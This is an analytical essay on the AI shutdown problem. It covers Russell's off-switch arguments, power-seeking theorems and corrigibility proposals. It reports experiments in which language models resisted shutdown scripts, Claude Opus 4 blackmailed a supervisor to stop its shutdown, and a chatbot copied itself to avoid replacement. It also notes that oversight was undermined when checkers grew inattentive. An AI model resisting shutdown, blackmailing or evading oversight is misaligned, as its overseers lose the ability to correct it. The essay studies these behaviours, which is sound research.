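His attitude to risk has changed along with his sense of urgency. In 2019 he described LeCun and Russell as differing over how much risk to accept. In the October 2026 letter he writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Nobody can apply that literally to a technology that is also used to find medicines, but it puts him on the side he had assigned to Russell.

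In the letter, Bengio asks researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He thinks their work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of getting the next model out. He admits that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. A stronger reason, which he doesn't discuss at length, is that if the worried researchers leave, people who aren't worried will do the testing. Bengio's stake in the answer makes the letter harder to assess, since he also tells his readers that LawZero lacks time and people like them.

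## Does a fixed objective lead a machine to protect itself?

Bengio, Hinton and Russell all expect a capable machine with a goal to resist being switched off. Omohundro had made the argument by 2007, and Russell illustrates it with a robot that disables a person who might switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. In his 2019 exchange with LeCun, Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation". He was right about his model, but he had set several quantities in it to zero. The model also can't show how many other objectives would have the same effect, or whether trained systems pursue objectives in this way.

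### The arithmetic of the coffee robot

Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and the person has a probability p of 0.01 of switching the robot off before it delivers. Going straight for the coffee is worth 1 − p, or 0.99. Disabling the person first is worth g(1 − q) − c, where g (at most 1) discounts the reward for the time the detour takes, q is the probability that other people stop the robot in retaliation, and c is the penalty the designers set for disabling anyone.

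| Situation | p | g | q | c | Straight for the coffee | Disabling the person first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's model | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The detour takes time | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Other people may retaliate | 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The designers add a penalty | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| All three, but the person is reaching for the switch | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

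Russell is right when delay, retaliation and penalty are all zero. Even a p of one in a billion is then enough, which is why he could say in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that the chance might be "however small". But any cost above 0.01 reverses the result in this example. In effect, Zador was claiming that q is larger than p, and LeCun that c is.

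The last row of the table is less reassuring because Russell's model assumes a fixed chance that the person will switch the robot off, whereas people switch off machines for reasons. If someone has seen the robot do something alarming and is reaching for the switch, p might be 0.5 or higher. The robot then does better to disable the person, even though the delay, the risk of retaliation and the penalty would have outweighed the benefit a minute earlier. This means the robot's incentive to interfere increases when people have good reason to switch it off.

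LeCun could raise the penalty. Because p can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1 protects everybody from a robot whose coffee is worth 1. But the penalty has to grow with the value of the task. If designers reuse the software for a job worth 1,000 and leave the penalty at 1, then with p back at 0.01, disabling the person is worth 999 and leaving them alone is worth 990. A flat prohibition, which no reward can outweigh, avoids this problem.

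But a prohibition covers only what the designers thought to include. Suppose the robot could also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can follow it, and that this plan is worth 0.995. Once the designers have forbidden it to disable people, locking the door is its best plan. If they forbid that too, it will choose another plan worth more than 0.99, such as Zador's forcefield. The designers also can't forbid everything that makes a shutdown less likely, because that would rule out walking briskly to the café. They have to describe what makes a plan acceptable, which again requires writing down what people want.

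In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI and three colleagues examined a neater solution, which gives the machine a reward to make up for being switched off. If the coffee robot receives 1 for a shutdown, the same as for the coffee, going straight for the coffee is worth exactly 1 and disabling the person can't be worth more. But the reward has to be exactly right, because at 0.9 the robot gains a little by disabling the person, and at 1.1 it gains by provoking somebody into switching it off. Soares and his colleagues also wanted the robot to repair a broken switch, but even the right reward gives it no reason to do so.

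The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result of this kind, which David Thorstad explains and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley's agent can stop people from pressing its shutdown button, press the button itself, or leave it alone. Under his assumptions, the agent will stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will press it if it prefers what it expects from being shut down. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

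One of those assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad objects that a request can matter to an agent in itself. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but would also rather drop it when he says to. A robot with that kind of preference needn't be indifferent to tampering with the button. But the coffee robot has no such preference unless somebody gives it one.

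Engineers can also aim for neutrality directly. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents to have no preference between a short life and a long one. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button that makes the game last longer. In an example that Thorstad works through, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand more coins. Designers can therefore write an objective that doesn't make a machine protect itself, but they have to do so on purpose, and the machine will be less useful when it would be good for it to stay on.

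### How many objectives favour staying on

LeCun and Zador could still reply that Russell had picked an unusual objective. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to measure how unusual it was. The final version, from 2021, cites LeCun and Zador's article and the Facebook thread as background to a disagreement its theorems are meant to clarify.

In a simple example of the main idea, a machine can reach any of four end states equally easily and then stays there for good. In one of them it is off. If rewards are assigned at random, so that each state is equally likely to get the highest one, three quarters of the reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. With a thousand end states, the figure would be 99.9%.

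Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't require random rewards. If a reward function gives the four states 10, 7, 4 and 1, those numbers can be assigned in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. So even if the original function makes shutdown the best outcome, 18 of the 24 versions don't. The general theorem, which covers any reward function and a wide range of environments, guarantees only that at least as many versions favour the larger group of end states as favour the smaller one.

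They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but ignoring the usual score. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game stops on one final screen. If he survives, he can reach thousands of different situations and stay in any of them. For most reward functions over those situations, the best policy therefore avoids immediate death, even if the machine neither enjoys the game nor fears the ghosts.

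Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward a machine could get from a given position, taken over many possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a machine that can only stay where it is has a power of 1/2, one that can choose between two places to stay has 2/3, and one that can choose between three has 3/4. Seeking power in this sense isn't always best. In one of their examples, the move that leads to greater power is best for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest.

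This result is a fair answer to Zador, because it shows that in worlds like Pac-Man's, having an objective usually leads a machine to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such machines would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. The result doesn't address killing, so it doesn't contradict Zador's guess that a robot would rarely do best to kill everyone.

LeCun's argument holds up better than Zador's. The result about shutdown concerns a machine that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. A robot that earns its whole reward from one delivery gains nothing from an unlimited future, so the theorem doesn't weaken LeCun's point that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. The theorem also treats all the versions of a reward function alike, whereas engineers choose one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers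 usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. They also note that their theorems describe the best possible behaviour in a simplified world that the machine can observe completely. Trained systems rarely find the best policy, and Turner and colleagues write that they have not proved that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

### What counting objectives leaves out

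Gallow, another philosopher, asked a similar question in *Instrumental Divergence*, with fewer assumptions about the environment. The agent in the paper has randomly chosen desires about whole ways the world could turn out. Between any two acts, these desires are equally likely to favour either one. This agrees with the four-state example, in which shutdown beats any one of the other three states half the time and does worse only against the option of staying on and choosing among those three later.

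Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires favour acts that leave more choices open, acts that leave less to chance and, as Omohundro predicted, acts that protect the agent's present desires. He finds no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. Someone who shares Russell's concern could reply that a bias towards keeping present desires is still a problem, because LeCun relied on people being able to change a machine's objective.

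Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea, finding some truth in it but doubting that it predicts much. It is often impossible to rank two options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a laboratory gives more power than a bank account to a machine that wants to cure a disease, but less to one that wants to buy land. The ranking is clearer when one option offers nearly complete control, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome is well placed whatever it wants. The argument is therefore of little use for predicting what a household robot would do. It is strongest for a machine with a realistic chance of controlling everything, the kind Russell's critics found hardest to believe in.

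In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to using theorems like Turner's as evidence that AI endangers humanity. He points out that something can be useful for many of an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it by any means. Money would help Thorstad with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other goals. To show that machines threaten humanity, somebody has to show both that they would find power useful and that they would care so little about everything else that they would take it from people.

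His cleverest objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a place the machine can never leave. It has many connected rooms where the machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the small example had 97 Dreamland rooms and three other end states, 97% of random reward functions would send the machine to Dreamland. So if counting states predicted behaviour, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated machine would regard the rooms as all much the same, but that means giving up the claim that counting states predicts behaviour.

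The second answer also seems right for the coffee example, because the robot's objective assigns zero value to every sheep-counting room, just as it does to shutdown. But this also shows that Russell's argument never depended on counting outcomes. The coffee robot avoids shutdown because it can't deliver coffee when it is off, however many ways of being off there are. Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that self-protection is common among all possible objectives, but not the claim that it is common among the jobs people actually give machines, since a machine has to be running to do nearly all of them.

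Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to bring the theorems closer to trained systems. They assumed that training fixes a machine's behaviour in the situations it has met, and that the machine is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with that behaviour. In a new situation where shutdown is one option among many, most of those functions favour an option other than shutdown. Thorstad replies with the example of coming across somebody's unattended albino snake. You have never been in that situation, and you could steal the snake, kill it or frighten children with it, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you have learned something general about other people's property. He argues that language models also learn general lessons, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

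Turner had reached a similar conclusion about his own work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a March 2024 memo, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and gives the power-seeking paper as an example. He borrows a case from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who applied the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. Almost none of the functions that get the training sums right also get the remaining sums right, so counting functions suggests that the network will memorise its examples and fail on new ones. In practice, networks learn to add. Training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data, so the number of bad possibilities is weak evidence of what it will produce.

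Turner's memo doesn't cover systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and he worries about people giving agents large projects. A commenter asked him about training a powerful model for a very long time on tasks that reward only the outcome, until it learned to pursue outcomes in general. He replied, "You train for agency, you might well get agency," though he didn't think disaster would necessarily follow. Companies have since moved a long way in that direction and now train models by trial and error to finish long tasks on their own. His criticism of his own theorems still stands, but his reassurance covers a smaller share of AI systems than it did in 2024.

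### What language models do when a shutdown is coming

Thorstad thinks the most comprehensive experiment on shutdown is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems, and each model ran a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

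The researchers had told these models only to solve the problems. When they added an instruction to accept the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they made it clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, and to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

The placement of the instruction also mattered. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can halt AI agents, emphasises that most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. This is surprising because the system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and companies generally train models to give it more weight, so it is the obvious place for a developer to put such a safeguard.

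Two members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions were unclear. When they explained to three of the models that continuing to ask for the next problem would allow the shutdown, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A machine with a survival instinct ought to have resisted more after being told this. Palisade, however, told the Guardian in October 2025 that it had found models more likely to resist when told they would never run again.

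These results partly support both sides of the 2019 debate. The first result supports Russell, because three of the models kept going past a shutdown although they had only been given a task and not told to value their own operation. The effect of one added sentence supports LeCun, who had said that simple terms would prevent the behaviour. But Grok 4 needed an extreme version of the sentence, and the system prompt result shows that a sensible safeguard can work less well than expected, which designers learn only by testing it. The retaliation Zador described played no part, because nobody in the experiment could retaliate.

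Thorstad thinks the results give little reason to expect resistance in a catastrophe. The models faced no situation in which carrying on would harm anyone, this is one study of one kind of task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance after the first clear instruction. He is right that the experiment can't show what a model would do if lives depended on its stopping. His interpretation is less reassuring about ordinary agents, whose instructions are often vague and whose users rarely think to mention shutdown. The three models resisted about nine times in ten in the condition that looks most like everyday use.

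In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The experimenters had left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so the result shows that it was capable of blackmail but not how often it would resort to it in a real office.

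### How people retell the tests

Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* criticizes public figures for describing such experiments without mentioning what the researchers told the models. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, has often described how GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely told the worker that it was visually impaired. According to the transcripts, the researchers had told the model to hire somebody and given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and a false name. They also reminded it of its task when it lost track. OpenAI's published description left these details out.

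Hinton is the essay's other example. In a lecture in London in July 2025, he described a chatbot that learned that another version would replace it and copied itself to the new server. He said the chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay traces the story to an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. The chatbot then learned from an email that its replacement would work towards a different aim.

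When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4. He defended the general argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve its goals, "even if it is never externally given the goal of surviving". This is almost the same as Russell's coffee argument, but it doesn't justify the way Hinton told the story, because a model that protects a goal somebody has just called all-important may have no desire to survive apart from that goal.

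But the missing details weaken Russell's argument less than the essay suggests. The experimenters told the chatbot to care about renewable energy but didn't tell it to care about its own survival. It copied itself because that served its goal, as Russell predicted. With the phrase "at all cost", the experimenters told the chatbot to ignore every other consideration, which in effect set the safeguard penalty to zero, as Russell did in his model. The experiment therefore shows that his mechanism can operate in a language model, but not that it does so under more normal instructions. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear machines that trick people to avoid shutdown "unless, of course, we tell them to". But people do give machines single-minded instructions, and some will do so without knowing Russell's argument.

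Melanie Mitchell, whom the magazine also interviewed, attacks the argument itself. She says that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can interfere. She is right about people, but they also care about friends, the law and getting home on time. In the calculation above, they would already have a large c without anyone specifying it. Her objection works against anyone who expects every intelligent system to behave like the coffee robot, but Russell's claim is about machines with only one objective.

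Mitchell also borrows a comparison from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks people imagine AI as being like a large corporation, which pursues shareholder value whatever the damage. Russell had used corporations in 2019 to make the opposite point, that something that optimises a fixed objective already exists and is already hard to switch off. Mitchell and Russell agree about how companies behave, but disagree about whether companies are a good guide to how machines would behave.

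Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist in the Basque Country, disagrees with Hinton more deeply. He holds that self-preservation can't be a subgoal. Things matter to a living cell because it has to keep rebuilding itself or fall apart. For a machine to care about its survival, it would need a body it had to maintain in a similar way. Such a machine would serve people poorly, since it might refuse a trip to Mars as too dangerous. A language model has no such body to maintain, and what it writes has no effect on whether it continues to exist.

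This may be a good account of what caring is, but the maths experiment measured whether the models stopped, and a program can fail to stop without caring about anything. Di Paolo's view is more useful for explaining how fragile the behaviour was. A sentence about how the script worked removed the models' resistance, but no sentence would remove an animal's urge to stay alive. Mitchell acknowledged to the magazine that systems with access to somebody's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if they were only playing a role.

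### A machine that learned from people

The coffee robot chooses the plan that scores highest, so anyone who knows p, g, q and c can predict what it will do. LeCun's planner would be predictable in much the same way, because engineers could read its guardrail costs. Nobody can look up c in a language model, because whatever determines whether it accepts a shutdown is spread across billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. This is why a change of wording can take a model's resistance from about 90% to zero. Wording would affect the coffee robot only if it changed one of the four quantities.

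These models have learned from people some of the other concerns that Mitchell's coffee-fetcher has. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, as the machine in Russell's book does. It refused, saying that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act, since o3 could say that cheating was against its user's wishes and then plan to cheat.

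Bengio suggested imitation as a second source of such behaviour, and it could make a model resist even when it had no task left to finish. An experiment could check whether models still resist once their task is done. A machine that protects itself only for the sake of its task should stop resisting then, as LeCun said the coffee robot would, but a model acting out a familiar story might not. Rewarding models for finished work may also have given them a habit of carrying on. This third explanation fits the maths test best, because the scene was not dramatic and the models mostly complied once they had clear instructions to stop.

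The right fix for the behaviour depends on its cause. Better instructions would be enough if the models were only confused, but a habit learned in training needs different training, and a real subgoal would grow stronger as the tasks became more valuable. *The Law of Stop* points to a safeguard that doesn't depend on the cause. A model's refusal to shut down is only text until another program carries it out, so the people who run that program can decide what it will execute. This works only while they stay attentive. *The Law of Stop* reports that in exercises where models tried to undermine human oversight, they succeeded as much because the people checking them had grown trusting and inattentive as because the models were skilful.

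## Would uncertainty about preferences make machines safer?

Developers can add safeguards to an AI agent, such as a program that blocks certain commands, but the agent may still have a reason to get past them. Russell's proposal is meant to remove that reason. A machine that aims only to give a person what she wants, and is unsure what that is, should do better by letting her stop it. Most of the researchers who dismissed Russell's account of the problem never discussed this proposal. The serious criticism came mainly from people who shared his worries, and much of it concerns one small calculation.

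### When it pays to ask

In the off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide. Suppose it estimates that the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets her decide, and she knows whether the plan is good for her, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

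But people make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, she will stop some good plans and allow some bad ones, and asking is worth 6 − 10e. Asking is better than acting without asking only if e is below 0.4. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Asking first | Asking is better if the person's error rate is below |
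|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never better |

In this example, the robot asks the person only when the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. The last row shows a machine that is certain of its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a machine has no reason to leave its off switch working unless the person is perfectly rational.

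Her answer also has to depend on whether the plan is good. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her answer. Asking her would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the more realistic assumption that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, someone who answers wrongly 12% of the time when the plan would gain or lose 10 will answer wrongly about 45% of the time when it would gain or lose only 1. The robot in the first row would ask her about the important decision and make the trivial one itself, roughly as a good assistant would.

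*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to stop a confident machine from asking. Neth adapts an example from Russell's book in which Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, only slightly more, because it prevents only a one-in-ten chance of a mildly bad stay. Rob therefore books the room without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer would misrepresent what she wants, whether because he mishears her or because she is lying, perhaps to herself.

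A mistake about a hotel would matter little, but Neth worries that the same reasoning would apply to another of Russell's examples, a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people will approve, it won't ask them first. Neth accepts that a machine might defer to people in almost every case, but one irreversible mistake could be disastrous. Deferring that often would still fall short of the "provably beneficial" machines Russell had promised.

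Neth also doubts that machines will always value learning. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't be expected to make a decision worse if the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A real machine may not meet either condition. Exact updating takes an impractical amount of computation, so the machine would have to allow for its own errors. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case make it rational to refuse information, because evidence can mislead. Russell once suggested that his machines should be averse to risk, so he would have to choose a kind of caution that avoids this problem.

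Russell had anticipated the general complaint. He writes in his book that a proof about AI systems has to start from assumptions that hold in the real world, and that otherwise "you've proved something about an imaginary world". His analogy is an engineer who treats a steel beam as perfectly rigid, which is harmless as long as the real beam bends only slightly. The hotel example suggests that the off-switch result is more sensitive to its assumptions, since an error rate of 2% is enough to change what Rob does.

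### A robot with the wrong starting beliefs

The off-switch game was attractive because nobody would have to write down the right objective. But whether Rob asks depends on his initial beliefs about Alice, and Neth suspects that the right initial beliefs are just as hard to write down.

Carey had made a similar point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), using a programming error. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley name for what researchers now usually call assistance games, such as the one with staples and paper clips.) In one of Carey's examples, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 to the person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person says. She therefore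 loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 overall. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the robot.

Adding a shutdown command makes no difference, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on, whichever value is right. Carey then considers a robot that stops automatically when told to, whatever it believes. The person can now order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. Even this fails if the robot can find a route around the point where the command works. Carey argues that an off switch is for occasions when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the machine having the right beliefs. That is sound engineering, and uncertainty about preferences doesn't meet this requirement on its own.

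Russell's answer in the book relies on his second principle, that a machine must not rule out any preference in advance. It could begin with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the evidence badly. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's Berkeley centre, discussed this in a late 2019 issue of his Alignment Newsletter devoted to the book. He thought the approach could work in principle but might need too much computation, and he found it unclear how it would handle changing preferences. He considered objections like Carey's serious only if people can't write down even a reasonable set of starting beliefs, which he called "quite a strong claim". This is a good reply to worries about the starting beliefs but not to Carey's example, in which the faulty robot's beliefs about the unknown quantity were correct and the mistake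 was in the formula that used it.

Another objection concerns human behaviour, Russell's main source of evidence about preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that an action depends both on what a person wants and on how well she pursues it, but an observer sees only the action. When the chess player in Russell's example blunders, she may have wanted to win and overlooked a threat, or wanted to make exactly that move and done so perfectly. Or perhaps she wants to lose but usually wins because she is bad at choosing losing moves.

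Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any preferences are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Observing her for longer doesn't solve this, because even perfect predictions of her behaviour would fit many different preferences. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either. The theory that everything she does is exactly what she wants is probably simpler than the truth, and the theory that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want is about as simple as the truth. The machine therefore needs assumptions about human irrationality that it can't get from behaviour alone.

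This result undermines the idea of a machine that learns only by watching, but the task isn't hopeless. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must share some of the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to use this agreement. A language model trained on a lot of chess writing will also label the player's move a blunder, so training on human writing may already supply some of these assumptions. But nobody has a list of the assumptions a model acquires this way, and some could be wrong.

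### When the robot has learned enough

The best-known objection came from MIRI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers because it is uncertain about people's preferences, but the more it learns about them, the less reason it has to defer. *Updated deference*, a LessWrong page, adds that the machine can predict this, so it may do better to stay switched on, learn what it needs from people and then act without them.

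The off-switch example can show why. Suppose the robot has a second plan, which is worth +10 whenever the first is bad. If it asks about the first plan and the person switches it off, it never tries the second, so asking is still worth 6. If it blocks the switch, studies her until it knows which plan she would like and then carries it out, it can expect 10. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves recognised that other sources of information could have this effect.

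Scott Alexander, who had welcomed the remedy in his 2020 review, admitted that he struggled for a long time to understand this objection. He explained it in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He imagines an AI that has somehow learned that people want the universe filled with paper clips in their favourite colour. When they try to shut it down, it asks what the colour is, and once they tell it, it no longer needs them.

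Russell replied that an AI could reach this state only if its starting beliefs ruled out everything except coloured paper clips, which his proposal forbids. He saw no problem with the machine staying on to watch if watching was guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, he thought, it would have reason to ask permission. He added that if the machine's final estimate of human preferences were off by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

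The last reply is weaker than it sounds, because Russell measures the error by how much people would lose from it, so a small error does little harm by definition. He had argued since 2014 that leaving one thing out of an objective can be disastrous when a powerful machine optimises the rest. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects to learn anything useful, which can happen long before it is certain or right. Alexander didn't feel able to judge between them, but he saw that the dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong idea of human preferences that no evidence would correct.

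*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows how a machine can fail to learn a person's goal even if its starting beliefs are reasonable. If an action makes sense for two different goals, watching even a perfectly rational person choose it can't show for certain which goal she has. Filling a kettle is the right first step for both tea and coffee, so a robot that thought the two equally likely will still think so after watching her do it. If it sees no way to learn more, it will act on the average of the possibilities, which Russell says is no different from having a fixed objective. The person can prevent this by choosing actions that reveal her preferences, as in the Berkeley game in which she makes one staple and one paper clip.

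Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, changed the game's assumptions one at a time. They call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. First, they let the game last 100 rounds and gave the robot two actions, one worth −1 per round and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down. In the original game it would obey, but with 99 rounds left it might still discover the good action, so it stays on and does nothing until the next round. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because a rational person would say "shut down" only if the robot had nothing worthwhile left to do.

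Their other two changes are harder to fix together. A person judging a long plan will make mistakes, which gives the robot a reason to overrule her. She could judge one small step at a time instead, but then the robot would have to ask her even before picking up a mug. If her time has any value, a robot that serves her preferences will sometimes act without asking. Gleave wrote that he wouldn't want an assistant that needed his approval for every minor action, and Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

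Shah had also noticed in 2019 that the original game ends too soon. He imagined a robot that disables its off switch, does nothing and watches until it understands why the person wanted to stop it, and he thought this was "hardly a catastrophic outcome". That is true if the robot's beliefs are sound, but if they aren't, nobody can switch it off when it begins to act.

### When the robot knows more than the person

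All these versions of the game assume that the person knows whether a plan is good for her. A machine clever enough to worry Russell would often know things she doesn't. Russell and his colleagues examined this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). It describes an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

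| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should say no, because running the code would be worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 should say yes. The average result is 1. The assistant can raise the average to 7/4 by running the older code without asking, since at worst that code fails, and asking only about the newer code. So even when the user is perfectly rational and the assistant acts only for her benefit, the best policy sometimes involves acting without asking her.

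If the assistant could say which code it has, the person could refuse both bad combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can tell the person everything it has observed never needs to bypass her. But if it can tell her only part of what it knows, it may do best to ask her less often than if it could tell her nothing. Giving her more information of her own can have the same effect.

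A sensible user would agree in advance to the policy of the assistant in this example. But she can't easily distinguish this assistant from one that bypasses her because its beliefs are wrong. An off switch is most valuable when the assistant's beliefs are wrong.

Some later theory supports Russell. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuild the off-switch game so that the robot learns from the person's choices. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had allowed for irrational people, but Benavoli and colleagues object that it modelled them as choosing whatever is worst for them. They instead give the person ordinary human limits, and prove that the robot will then stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Standard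 neural networks don't meet this condition because they produce a single best guess. Benavoli and colleagues don't claim that representing uncertainty is enough to keep the robot under supervision.

For the shutdown problem itself, they add a rule that a command to stop outranks any amount of success at the task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi also ranks the machine's priorities, placing two separate objectives, deferring to people and keeping the switch accessible, above the reward for the task. Nayebi proves that the machine then accepts shutdown in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for making a machine with any goal accept changes to that goal. The paper argues that the off-switch result works only for a machine that already aims to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.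 In these proposals the machine obeys because its designers put obedience first, which is closer to LeCun's guardrail of submission to humans than to a machine that stops because it might be wrong. They also share his problem of defining obedience precisely enough.

### Why the remedy drew so little response

Technical readers were kinder to the remedy than these objections suggest. Bill Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, called the book "great" and was proud that it resembled his 2012 paper, which won a prize for AI safety research but, he says, has since been largely forgotten. Shah agreed with Russell's main change, which was to build machines that achieve people's objectives instead of their own. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) praised how Shah had set Russell's views in context, although MIRI researchers were among the remedy's main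 critics.

Other researchers may have ignored the remedy partly because they had no practical version of it to try. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, acknowledge in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that assistance games remained "poorly studied" as a way to train AI assistants. Earlier experiments had mostly used small grids and about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons. The approach was hard to scale up because planning under uncertainty about the goal takes an enormous amount of computation, and the assistant needs a realistic model of how people behave.

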